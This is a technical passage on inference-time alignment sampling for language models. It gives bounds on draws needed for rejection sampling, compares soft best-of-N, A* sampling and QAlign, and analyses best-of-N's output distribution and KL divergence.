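N ≥ ln(1/((1 − γ)ε)) · (f′)⁻¹(D_f/(γε)),

where γ is any number between 0 and 1. It divides the permitted error between the cap and the risk of running out of draws. Since 1 − γ appears only inside a logarithm, γ can be close to 1 at little cost. For the χ²-divergence of the two-outcome example at ε = 0.01, the guarantee falls from about 52,000 draws to about 9,300. With the KL divergence, the old factor of 4 sits in the exponent, and removing it takes the guarantee from more than 10^280 draws to about 10^71. Flamich and Wells also analyse a sampler that needs no cap at all, with a budget of exp((KL + 1.06)/ε) when KL is in nats (units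 of the natural logarithm).

### Why the rates cannot be much better

The upper bound holds for every pair of distributions with a given divergence. To show that it is tight, Block and Polyanskiy construct one pair for which any rule requires nearly that many draws. Both distributions are Bernoulli, with only two outcomes. The base policy produces the rare outcome with probability ε/N and the target produces it with probability 2ε, so the target-to-base ratio is 2N. By the N-fold bound, N draws can raise the rare outcome's probability to at most ε, half of what the target requires, so the error is at least ε.

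We still need to check that the divergence is not too large. The rare outcome contributes (ε/N) · f(2N), which is at most 2ε · f′(2N) by convexity. The common outcome contributes at most f(1/2), a constant. So N draws can be too few when the divergence is about 2ε · f′(2N). Solving for N gives a lower bound of order (f′)⁻¹(D_f/(2ε)), which matches the upper bound except for constants and the logarithm.

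The construction illustrates the exponential rate for KL. With ε = 0.01 and N equal to one billion, the base policy produces the rare outcome once in 100 billion responses, and the target produces it 2% of the time. The KL divergence between them is only 0.41 nats, yet every selection rule still has an error of at least 0.01 after a billion draws.

One weakness of this theorem, acknowledged in the paper, is that the pair of distributions depends on N. For each budget, the theorem gives a pair for which that budget is too small, but it does not give a single pair that stays difficult as the budget grows. For the pair just described, the best rule matches the target exactly after about 2.02 billion draws. So for every fixed base policy and target, the best rule might do much better than the rate once N is large enough.

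A second theorem of Block and Polyanskiy mostly rules this out. For any ζ > 0 and any f that meets a mild growth condition, there is a fixed pair of distributions whose error is at least a constant times (D_f/f′(N))^(1+ζ) for all sufficiently large N. With the χ²-divergence, the error for this pair falls no faster than 1/N^(1+ζ), while the upper bound is 1/N up to logarithmic factors. ζ can be arbitrarily small, but this construction needs it to be positive because a density ratio with a heavier tail would make the divergence infinite.

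Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, reach the same rates using coverage, which is the probability under the target that the density ratio is at least M. They show that on the order of M · log(1/ε) samples are enough if the coverage at level M is of order ε. They also note that the 2023 lower bounds already show the divergence version is tight up to logarithmic factors.

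### Worst cases and particular cases

These rates are tight for the hardest pair of distributions with a given divergence, but they can be far too high for other pairs. The two-outcome example has a KL divergence of about 1.61 nats and a χ²-divergence of about 24. At ε = 0.01, the KL rate gives about 10^70 draws and the χ² rate about 2,400, but about 230 draws are more than enough.

The KL figure is so large because a guarantee based on the KL divergence alone must cover every target with a divergence of 1.61 nats. One such target gives 2% of its probability to a response whose ratio is about 10^35, and no realistic number of samples would get within 0.01 of that target. In the two-outcome example, no ratio exceeds 50, and knowing this removes nearly all of the 70 orders of magnitude.

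The χ²-divergence penalises large ratios more strongly and so is less misleading, but it can also give a very inaccurate estimate of how many samples are needed. The coverage profile remains a better guide.

### The effect of response length

Longer responses can raise the KL divergence as well as the largest ratio. By the chain rule, which *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) applies to language models, the KL divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens. Each term is the average, under the target, of the log-ratio of the target's next-token probability to the base policy's. If the KL divergence is 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response has a total of 10 nats, and exp(10) is about 22,000. The KL rate also divides the exponent by ε, so at ε = 0.1 it is exp(100), or about 10^43.

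For a more typical case, suppose log w is roughly normal under the target, as it would be if many tokens each contributed a little, nearly independently. Its mean is the KL divergence, 10, and its variance must be 20 because the average of 1/w under the target must equal 1. By the E_N bound, every selection rule then has an error of at least 0.41 with 22,000 draws, and reducing the error to 0.01 takes more than 300 million draws. That is far fewer than 10^43 but still too many for a system that answers users. Doubling the length to 400 tokens raises exp(KL) from 22,000 to 485 million.

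The calculation applies only to targets that shift token probabilities throughout the response, as a change of style or a switch to a different model may do. If the target is instead the base policy conditioned on a correct answer, and the base policy is right one time in fifty, the largest ratio is 50 and the KL divergence is ln 50, about 3.9 nats, whether the answer has ten tokens or ten thousand. A KL-tilted policy whose reward lies between 0 and R also has a bounded ratio, at most exp(R/β). The chain rule still holds, but the average contribution per token shrinks as the response gets longer. Length then increases the number of samples needed only indirectly, for instance if the base policy solves longer problems less often.

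Access to partial responses does not by itself remove the exponential growth. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* considers samplers that can draw the next token after any partial response and query a reward model on that partial response. It proves worst-case lower bounds on running time that are exponential in the response length, with or without an approximate reward model.

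The number of samples needed can grow exponentially with response length when a sampler can check only complete responses. Suppose the base policy produces 40 fair coin flips and the target is one particular sequence that we do not know. Checking only complete sequences, a sampler needs about 2^40 draws, roughly a trillion, to have a good chance of finding it. If it could also check whether each partial sequence was correct so far, it would need only about 40 queries. More generally, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) explain in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that sampling from a reward-tilted language model is typically intractable without such guidance, but takes time linear in the length given exact values for all partial responses. Computing those values exactly is itself typically intractable, so methods that reject during generation have to use estimates.

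### Counting samples and counting computation

All of these results count draws and take each draw's density ratio as given. Flamich and Wells also prove a result about running time, which at first seems to contradict the sample counts. It concerns restricted Boltzmann machines, which are distributions over m-bit strings where each string's weight is a sum over the values of m additional hidden bits. The base distribution is uniform, so the density ratio is at most 2^m.

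They prove that, unless RP = NP, no algorithm can take the parameters of an arbitrary machine and produce a sample within 1/12 of its distribution in time polynomial in log₂ C∞. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The proof strengthens an earlier one by Agustsson and Theis. Since log₂ C∞ is at most m, such an algorithm could examine only a number of uniform strings polynomial in m. It would amount to a small circuit that turns random bits into approximate samples, and Long and Servedio showed in 2010 that no efficient algorithm can produce such a circuit for every machine unless RP = NP.

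The KL rate of exp(KL/ε) draws does not provide a shortcut here, even though the KL divergence can be far smaller than log C∞. Flamich and Wells explain that the truncated rejection sampler requires the exact density ratio and the exact divergence, neither of which is available for these machines. The unnormalised weight of a string is easy to compute because the sum over hidden bits factorises, but the normalising constant is hard to approximate even to within an exponentially large factor.

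The theorem also applies to the uncapped sampler, even though that sampler can work with unnormalised weights. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in m only if the KL divergence grows no faster than log m. If this were true of all restricted Boltzmann machines, the sampler would solve the problem that the theorem shows is hard. So unless RP = NP, the divergence grows faster for some of them, and the number of samples needed for those is more than polynomial in m.

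## Targets known only up to a constant

An alignment target is usually defined by exponentiating a reward, so its density ratio to the base policy is known only up to a constant. For the KL-tilted policy, the ratio is u(y)/Z, where u(y) = exp(r(y)/β) is the unnormalised weight of response y and Z is the average of u over responses drawn from the base policy. The reward model gives u(y) for any response, but nobody can compute Z exactly for a real language model.

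### What works without the constant

Exact rejection sampling still works. We choose any number B at least as large as every weight and accept each draw with probability u(y)/B. An unknown Z changes all the acceptance probabilities by the same factor, so accepted draws still follow the target. In the three-response example, the weights are 1, 3 and 15. Setting B = 15 gives the same acceptance probabilities as before, without requiring us to know that Z = 3.

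A loose bound wastes draws, because the sampler accepts one draw in B/Z on average. If we know only that no reward in the example exceeds 5, the safe choice is B = e^5, about 148, and an acceptance takes 49 draws on average instead of 5. Overestimating the highest reward by d multiplies the average number of draws by exp(d/β). At β = 0.05, an overestimate of 0.2 multiplies it by about 55.

Clipping is harder because capping the weight at B caps the ratio at M = B/Z, so choosing a particular clipping level requires knowing Z. No single value of B can serve as a standard, because adding ten to every reward leaves the target unchanged but multiplies every weight, and Z, by exp(10/β).

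In the earlier three-outcome example with the rare response and 230 draws, the best clipping level is about 50. If our estimate of Z is twice the true value, the sampler clips at 100 and its error rises from 0.010 to 0.054. If the estimate is half the true value, the sampler clips at 25 and the error is 0.171. More draws would fix the error caused by the overestimate, but not the one caused by the underestimate.

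### Estimating the constant

The natural estimate of Z is the average weight of the draws. Block and Shetty show that estimating Z to within a factor of 1 ± ε can take on the order of 1/ε² draws with any estimator, even when no density ratio exceeds 4. In their construction, the base policy solves a problem with an unknown probability p between 1/4 and 1/2, and the target returns only correct answers. The weight is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so Z = p. Estimating Z therefore means estimating a success rate, and telling a rate of 1/2 from one of 1/2 − 2ε takes on the order of 1/ε² draws.

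Sampling from the same target takes far fewer draws than estimating p, since we only have to return a correct answer if we have one. With p = 1/2, seven draws contain no correct answer less than 1% of the time, while estimating p with a standard error of 1% of its value takes 10,000 draws. In general, when the density ratio has a fixed bound, approximate sampling takes on the order of log(1/ε) draws.

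Block and Shetty explain the gap with a quantity that they call integrated coverage:

ICov_M = ∫₀^M Cov_t dt.

ICov_M is the area under the coverage profile from 0 to M. Estimating Z to relative accuracy ε takes on the order of M/ε draws, where M is large enough that ICov_M/M is at most about ε. The earlier rate for sampling, M · log(1/ε), only requires Cov_M to be at most about ε. So estimation depends on the average height of the profile between 0 and M, while sampling depends only on its height at M. The profile never rises, so its average is at least as large as its height at M. It also starts at 1, which prevents the average from shrinking faster than about 1/M. M must therefore be at least about 1/ε, which gives the 1/ε² in the number of draws.

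In the two-outcome example, the profile has height 1 up to a ratio of 0.505, height 0.5 from there to 50, and height 0 afterwards. Its total area, which always equals the average ratio C, is 25.25. Sampling can use a level just above 50, where the profile is already zero. For estimation at ε = 0.01, M has to be about 2,500 before the average height falls to 0.01, which makes M/ε about 250,000. A direct variance calculation gives a similar figure. The average of N weights has a relative standard error of √(χ²/N), so reducing the error to 1% takes about 243,000 draws, whereas the rejection sampler needs 193 to come within 0.01 of its target.

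In the classical theory of counting, estimating the number of solutions to many combinatorial problems is about as hard as drawing a solution at random, because fixing one variable at a time breaks the problem into smaller copies of itself. Block and Shetty do not assume this structure, and without it sampling is strictly easier than estimation.

If the χ²-divergence is infinite, a few enormous weights can badly distort a plain average. Block and Shetty therefore split the draws into groups, average the weights within each group, and take the median of those averages, so that one huge weight can distort only its own group's average. They also analyse an estimator that takes a high quantile of the weights and needs less computation. It rarely falls more than a fraction ε below Z but may exceed Z by a factor of up to M. Overestimating Z is safer than underestimating it when setting a cap, but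 an overestimate by a factor of M would multiply the number of draws needed by M.

A crude estimate of Z is enough for a clipped sampler, since a 50% overestimate increases the number of draws by only about 50%. In the two-outcome example, the average weight of 230 draws has a standard error of about a third of Z. (Huang and colleagues use draws to estimate a similar constant for a χ²-regularised policy, which the section on expected reward covers.) Some other samplers need no estimate.

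### Soft best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing N responses and choosing one at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights:

P(choose draw i) = exp(r(y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β).

The paper uses λ for the temperature β. As β falls to zero, the rule becomes best-of-N, and as β grows, it approaches a uniformly random choice among the N draws, which is the same as sampling from the base policy. Z cancels from the formula. In effect, the sampler uses the average weight of its N draws in place of Z.

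That substitution causes an error, because a response with a very large weight raises the average that its own weight is divided by. The paper derives the exact output distribution and from it the inequality

π_N(y) ≥ π*(y) · N/(N + w(y) − 1).

Only responses with a ratio above 1 can therefore come out less often than they should. The paper then shows that KL(π* ‖ π_N) is at most log(1 + χ²/N), which is of order 1/N. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is also at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N for any base policy. Having β ≥ 1/log(1 + 4Nε) is enough to keep the divergence below ε. With 1,000 draws and ε = 0.01, β can be as low as 0.27. At β = 0.05, the same guarantee would take about 12 billion draws.

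The paper also gives a lower bound on the total variation, C′/√(N − 1), where C′ is a constant that depends on the reward, the temperature and the moments of the weights. As stated, for a fixed base policy and reward, this cannot be right. Adding up the shortfalls that the inequality above permits gives

TV(π_N, π*) ≤ E_{π*}[max(w(y) − 1, 0)]/N ≤ C/N.

If C is finite, this falls below any positive constant divided by √N once N is large enough. The paper's set of responses is finite, so C is always finite. Its proof leads to the conclusion that every response is less probable under the sampler than under the target, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities add up to one.

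A lower bound of order 1/√N can hold only if C is infinite or grows at least as fast as √N. One example uses a different target for each N, which gives probability 1/√N to a response whose ratio is 2N. A single fixed target also works if its coverage at level M falls only as 1/√M, which requires unbounded ratios. In both cases, the E_N bound shows that every selection rule has error of at least order 1/√N, so the error comes from the base policy's coverage and not from soft best-of-N.

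For a fixed target with bounded weights, expanding the exact output distribution to second order gives

π_N(y) − π*(y) ≈ π*(y) · (C − w(y))/N.

Responses with a ratio above C are sampled too rarely and the rest too often, by amounts of order 1/N. This agrees with the statistical literature, which calls the procedure sampling-importance-resampling. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) proves that the corresponding weighted averages have a bias of order 1/N, uniformly over bounded functions. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024) shows that, under additional conditions, the total variation distance is exactly of order 1/N.

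The two-outcome example is a KL-tilted target if good responses score 1, bad ones score 0 and β is about 0.218, which gives good responses a weight of 99 and bad ones a weight of 1. With 230 draws, soft best-of-N returns a good response 44.2% of the time instead of the target's 50%. Its error is 0.058, compared with 0.005 for the rejection sampler. Halving soft best-of-N's error takes twice as many draws, and reducing it to 0.01 takes roughly 1,250 draws.

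The KL bound is valid but loose here. It gives 0.100 at 230 draws, where the true divergence is 0.007, and 0.0105 at 2,300 draws, where the true divergence is about 0.00006. For a fixed target with bounded weights, the divergence falls as 1/N² because it is roughly quadratic in small differences between probabilities. The paper's two-outcome calculation seems to show that the 1/N rate is attained, but it omits a correction of the same order as the terms it keeps.

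The paper proves that, with N draws, the relative shortfall in expected reward against the target is at most (L − 1)/(L − 1 + N), where L = exp(1/β)/Z is an upper bound on the density ratio when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the example, L = 50, so 230 draws guarantee a shortfall of at most 17.6%. The actual shortfall is 11.6%.

The selection probabilities also give an upper bound on how far the method has moved from the base policy. If p_i is the probability of choosing draw i from the N draws, then Σ p_i · ln(N · p_i) is 0 when all the draws have equal weight and ln N when one draw has all of it. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) shows that the average of this sum over batches is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the output from the base policy. A developer can therefore monitor a bound on that divergence without knowing Z or the probability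 of any response.

### A* sampling

A* sampling also uses only the unnormalised weights, but its error can fall much faster. Suppose responses from the base policy arrive at random moments, one per unit of time on average, so that response y arrives at rate π_ref(y). Dividing each arrival time by the response's weight u(y) makes heavily weighted responses arrive sooner. The rate for y becomes π_ref(y) · u(y), which equals Z · π*(y). After this rescaling, the first response to arrive is y with probability equal to its share of the total rate, which is π*(y). Z affects how long the first response takes to arrive but not which response it is.

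The procedure gives draw i an arrival time T_i, the sum of the first i independent exponential waiting times with mean 1, and returns the draw with the smallest T_i/u(y_i). Flamich and Wells describe the same rule on a logarithmic scale. They add noise G_i to each log-weight and return the draw with the largest ln u(y_i) + G_i. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, with each new value constrained to lie below the previous one.

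Soft best-of-N is nearly the same algorithm as A* sampling. It selects each draw with probability proportional to its weight, which is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each log-weight and taking the draw with the largest total. A* sampling differs only in that the noise decreases from one draw to the next. Later draws are therefore rarely selected unless their weights are large, so stopping the search early usually makes no difference.

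With an unlimited number of draws, A* sampling is exact. The depth-limited version stops after N draws, and its error is at most the probability that the overall winner would have come later. Flamich and Wells bound this probability by

(KL + 1.53)/log₂ N,

with the KL divergence in bits. This bound, which gives the budget quoted earlier for a sampler without a cap, holds even when the density ratio is unbounded, but it falls very slowly. For the two-outcome example, where the divergence is 2.33 bits, it gives 0.49 at 230 draws. That is no better than returning a single draw from the base policy. Reaching 0.01 would take about 10^116 draws.

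The sampler itself does much better than this. Block and Shetty prove that 2M · ln(3/ε) draws are enough when the coverage at level M is at most ε/3, which comes to about 570 draws here. A step in their proof implies something sharper. If the overall winner has ratio w, the probability that it comes after the first N draws is at most (w/(1 + w))^N. Averaging over the target gives

TV(π_N, π*) ≤ E_{π*}[(w(y)/(1 + w(y)))^N].

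At 230 draws this is 0.0053, almost the same as the error of a rejection sampler that knows the largest weight.

Adding the rare response with a ratio of 10,000 raises the bound to only 0.015. The best clipped sampler achieves 0.010, but this requires knowing Z and choosing M well. With 100,000 draws, the bound for A* sampling is below one in a million, and the method has no clipping level to adjust. A* sampling therefore looks like the best default among these selection rules for a user who has only a reward model. But the user still has to choose the number of draws, which, as Flamich and Wells point out, requires some knowledge of how far the target is from the base policy.

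### QAlign and Markov-chain sampling

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, avoid the constant by revising one response repeatedly instead of choosing among independent ones. Their method, QAlign, begins with a response from the base policy. At each step it picks a position in the current response uniformly at random, keeps the text before it, and has the base policy write a new ending. It then accepts the new response y′ in place of the current response y with probability

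min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) · |y|/|y′|},

where |y| is the length of y in tokens. If it rejects y′, it keeps y for another step.

This is an instance of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which compares the target probabilities of two responses. Z appears in both and cancels. The base policy's probabilities cancel too, because the new ending is sampled from the base policy. The length factor corrects for the choice of position, since each position is less likely to be picked in a longer response. With β = 0.5, QAlign always accepts a response of the same length with a higher reward, and it has about a 37% chance of accepting one whose reward is 0.5 lower. If the worse response is also twice as long, that chance halves to about 18%.

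The distribution of QAlign's current response converges to the KL-tilted policy as the number of steps grows, but Faria and Smith give no bound on the error after a fixed number of steps. Successive responses share their opening text, so QAlign is slower to explore very different answers, and the steps must run in sequence. However, the lower bound E_N does not apply, because QAlign can keep a promising opening from an old response and rewrite the rest, which no selection rule can do.

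In their experiments, Faria and Smith take a majority vote over the final answers of the responses in the chain or, for open-ended tasks, return the response that overlaps most with the others, rather than returning the last response. The results therefore measure the combined effect of sampling and voting. The natural comparison is weighted majority voting, which draws independent responses and weights each vote as soft best-of-N would. Both methods have the same target, so they differ mainly in how they sample.

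The broader of the two experiments used Tülu 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. Each method had 1,024 samples per question, and β was 0.5, a value tuned so that QAlign accepted about half of its proposals. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
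| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 |

QAlign leads on all five benchmarks. Its average lead over weighted voting is 7.9 points, but this falls to 3.3 points without IFEval, the one open-ended task. This is decent evidence that the chain finds better responses than independent sampling with the same number of samples, at least for a model of this size.

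The other experiment paired Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a reward model trained specifically on mathematics and used up to 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, best-of-N had a lower error rate than QAlign at first, but with more samples its error rate began to rise while QAlign's kept falling. The reward model was less reliable on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant clauses. This hurt best-of-N and weighted voting most. QAlign only matched plain majority voting, which ignores the reward model, and only with a large budget.

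### The methods compared

All the methods below need the weights u(y). The last column is for the two-outcome example with 230 draws.

| Method | What else it must know | Cost | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rejection sampling | An upper bound B on the weights | B/Z draws per acceptance | (1 − Z/B)^N · TV(π_ref, π*) | 0.005 if B is tight, 0.049 if B is twice too high |
| Clipped rejection sampling | Z to within a modest factor, and a level M | Order M · log(1/ε) draws | At most E_M + exp(−N(1 − E_M)/M) | 0.005 at M = 50 |
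| Estimating Z by the average weight | Nothing | Order χ²/ε² draws | Relative error ε in Z | About 33% of Z |
| Soft best-of-N | Nothing | N draws | At most C/N | 0.058 |
| Depth-limited A* sampling | Nothing | N draws | At most (KL + 1.53)/log₂ N, and often far less | At most 0.0053 |
| QAlign | How to continue a partial response | One new ending per step, in sequence | Tends to zero, with no stated rate | – |

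## The distribution that best-of-N produces

Unlike the samplers in the last section, best-of-N has no explicit target policy, only a reward model and a number of draws. We can still write down its output distribution exactly. This distribution is a KL-tilted policy, though usually for a different reward from the one the reward model gives.

### The probability of each response

For a response y, let F(y) be the probability that a draw from the base policy scores at most as high as y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The highest of N scores is at most the score of y only if all N scores are, which has probability F(y)^N. In the same way, all N scores are strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^N. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-N therefore returns y with probability

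π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives this law for any finite set of responses. In the three-response example from the first section, F is 0.6 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. With four draws, the formula gives 0.13 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.34 for C. If responses tie and the rule picks at random among the tied draws, the formula gives the total probability of the tied group, which is split among its responses in the same proportions as in a single draw.

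A long response usually has such a small probability that F and F⁻ almost coincide. The density ratio to the base policy is then

w_N(y) = N · F(y)^(N−1).

With 100 draws, best-of-N makes the best response 100 times as probable as it is under the base policy, a response at the 99th percentile of scores 37 times as probable, and the median response about 10^−28 times as probable. Only the top 4.5% of responses become more probable. No rule for selecting among N draws can raise a response's probability by more than a factor of N, and the highest-scoring responses come close to that limit. Applying best-of-N twice, by taking the best of N of its outputs, is the same as taking the best of N² draws from the base policy, as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) note in *BOND*.

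### Win rate and KL divergence

Suppose the reward model compares the output of best-of-N with one fresh response from the base policy. The comparison involves N + 1 independent draws, and if there are no ties, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh response therefore wins with probability 1/(N + 1), and best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1), or about 99% when N = 100. This win rate is measured with the same reward model used for selection, so it does not show that people would prefer the selected response.

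Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only lower the win rate. In the two-outcome example, where the base policy gives a good response 1% of the time, the win rate is 0.495 + g/2, where g is the probability that best-of-N returns a good response. With 230 draws the win rate is 95%, compared with 99.6% if there were no ties. The win rate here depends only on g, which illustrates Sriraman and Block's remark that expected reward is a special case of win rate when rewards are binary.

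The KL divergence from the base policy is the average of ln w_N over the outputs of best-of-N. Without ties, F(y) is uniform between 0 and 1 for a base-policy draw, so for the selected response it is the largest of N uniform numbers. The logarithm of that largest number averages −1/N, which gives

KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence from the base policy is 3.6 nats at N = 100, and each doubling of N adds about 0.7. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that this growth is slow. In the company's summarisation work, reinforcement learning could reach about 10 nats before true quality began to fall, and best-of-N would need around 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence.

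Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is in general an upper bound. OpenAI stated it only for distributions in which no single response has positive probability, and language models do give single responses positive probability. Many papers nevertheless used the formula as if it were always exact.

Their proof arranges the responses by increasing score along a line from 0 to 1, giving each an interval as long as its base probability. A uniformly random point on the line then picks a response from the base policy, and the rightmost of N such points picks the output of best-of-N. The KL divergence between the distributions of the rightmost point and a single uniform point is exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N. But the response depends only on which interval the point fell in. The rightmost point also tends to lie towards the right-hand end of its interval, and the formula includes this tendency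 even though it has no effect on the response. The formula therefore exceeds the KL divergence between best-of-N and the base policy by a sum of KL divergences inside the intervals, which is never negative.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound from the fact that processing a sample cannot increase a KL divergence. This argument also covers infinite sets of responses and other divergences. For example, it bounds the χ²-divergence by (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). When the divergence equals this bound, the average ratio C is N²/(2N − 1), about half the largest ratio.

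The formula exceeds the true KL divergence by at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability that two base-policy draws are identical. If that happens once in ten million pairs, the formula is within 0.002 nats of the true value at N = 100. It can be far too high when the model has few plausible answers. With two equally likely responses, the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at about 20 draws when they gave Gemma 9B, a small open model, prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" A pass/fail checker also limits the KL divergence because all passing responses tie. If a fraction p of base-policy responses pass, the KL divergence is at most ln(1/p).

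Their alternative estimator uses the base probability ε of the response that best-of-N actually returned. With g = 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the estimate is

(1 − g) · [ln N + (N − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (N − 1)/N] + g · ln(g/ε).

The estimator would equal the exact divergence if the returned response were the best one available and every other response had negligible probability. It agrees with the old formula when Nε is small and levels off at ln(1/ε) when Nε is large. If "good" and "bad" in the two-outcome example are single responses, then at 230 draws the true divergence is 3.83 nats, the old formula gives 4.44, and the estimator averages 3.85. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average is never below the true value. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials, but they have not proved it. The estimator does not fix the problem of a pass/fail checker with many different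 passing responses, because each one has a tiny ε. Fixing that requires treating all the passing responses as a single response and using the pass rate as ε.

Since the formula overstates the KL divergence, published comparisons that rely on it make best-of-N look worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues also compare best-of-N with a rule that keeps drawing until a score passes a threshold. This is rejection sampling towards the top fraction p of the base policy, which takes 1/p draws on average and has a KL divergence of ln(1/p). For the same win rate, the threshold rule needs fewer draws on average than best-of-N but has a higher KL divergence. To match the 99% win rate of best-of-100, for example, it needs only about 50 draws on average, but its KL divergence is 3.9 nats instead of 3.6.

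### The reward that best-of-N optimises

The density ratio N · F^(N−1) can also be written as N · exp((N − 1) ln F). This matches the KL-tilted ratio, exp(r/β)/Z, if r = ln F, 1/β = N − 1 and Z = 1/N. Without ties, best-of-N is therefore exactly the policy that maximises

E_π[ln F(y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)/(N − 1).

Sessa and colleagues derive this identity and use it to train a model to imitate best-of-N. For discrete responses, they add a correction of between 0 and (ln N)/(N − 1) to the reward ln F. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) also finds that best-of-N is essentially the policy that KL-regularised training would learn from a monotone transformation of the reward.

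The transformed reward depends only on rank. If response C in the three-response example scored 100 instead of 2.71, best-of-4 would still return it 34% of the time, while the KL-tilted policy with β = 1 would return almost nothing else. The logarithm gives more weight to improvements near the bottom of the ranking. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises ln F by 0.69, as much as moving from the median to the top, while moving from the 99th percentile to the top raises it by only 0.01. Sessa and colleagues conclude that the objective encourages avoiding bad responses more than finding excellent ones, and they conjecture that this and the dependence on rank make it more resistant to reward hacking. Ignoring the size of scores protects against a reward model that exaggerates differences, but it doesn't help when a bad response is ranked first.

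### When it resembles the KL-tilted policy for the original reward

The target usually depends on the reward itself, not on the logarithm of its rank. With only two scores this makes no difference, because every policy that shifts probability from the lower score to the higher is KL-tilted for some β. With three scores it does matter. In the three-response example, the target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Best-of-3 returns A about as often as the target does, but C much too rarely. With seven draws, C is about right at 0.52, but A has almost disappeared. N = 7 minimizes the total variation distance from the target, but that distance is still 0.17. For a rejection sampler, it is 0.08 with seven draws and below 0.005 with twenty.

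*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* makes a similar point with base probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05. Best-of-N stays clearly below the best achievable trade-off between reward and KL divergence until N is about 50, when it nearly always returns the top response. (Soft best-of-N can stay close to the optimum throughout if its temperature is well chosen.)

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show that for rewards without ties, the two policies coincide if and only if there is a maximum reward b and the shortfall of a base-policy draw from b is exponentially distributed with mean β(N − 1). This condition is equivalent to r = b + β(N − 1) ln F, so their theorem confirms the identity above and rules out any other case. An exponential shortfall has no upper limit, so a reward bounded between 0 and R cannot satisfy the condition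 exactly.

Best-of-N can come very close to a KL-tilted policy when N is large, because only the top of the score distribution then matters. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, their cumulative distribution function F is linear in the score, and ln F is nearly equal to F − 1 near the top. Best-of-100 is then within about 0.006 in total variation of the KL-tilted policy with β = 1/99. For smaller budgets, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes best-of-Poisson, which takes one draw plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones. Averaging F^k over a Poisson number k with mean μ gives exp(μ(F − 1)), which has the exponential shape of a tilted policy. With uniform scores, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base policy is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted policy with the same expected reward, compared with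 0.02 nats higher for best-of-2.

For long responses, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) show in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that best-of-N and the tilted policy have asymptotically equal expected rewards. They assume that tokens are independent, that the reward is a sum over tokens, and that N grows as exp(Δ), where Δ is the KL divergence from the base policy that the tilted policy is allowed and is proportional to the response length. By a general lemma, a policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most ε/β if its expected reward is within ε of the tilted policy's and its KL divergence from the base policy is no larger than the tilted policy's. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the asymptotic result to tokens that depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, with rewards that add up over neighbouring contexts. They prove that the KL divergence between best-of-N and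 the tilted policy, divided by the response length, tends to zero.

This is much weaker than closeness in total variation. A sum over many tokens is roughly normal, so the figures here assume normal scores, measured in standard deviations above the base policy's mean. Tilting shifts the distribution of scores without narrowing it, whereas best-of-N also narrows it. Best-of-100 has an average score of 2.51 and a standard deviation of 0.43. A tilted policy with the same KL divergence from the base policy has an average of 2.69 and a standard deviation of 1. The total variation distance between the two is 0.41, and no other β brings it below 0.40. At 10,000 draws, with the KL divergences matched again, the distance is 0.54. In the limit that these theorems study, it tends to 1 even though the KL divergence per token tends to 0.

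Mroueh gives a bound for finite N when rewards lie between −B and B. With temperature β and N = exp(Δ), the KL divergence of best-of-N from the tilted policy is at most √(2π) · (B/β) · (exp(2B/β) − 1)/√N. A tilted policy can move Δ nats from the base policy only if 2B/β is at least Δ, so exp(2B/β) is at least N and the bound grows with N despite the factor 1/√N. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) correctly warns that best-of-N does not necessarily approximate the tilted policy outside the asymptotic setting.

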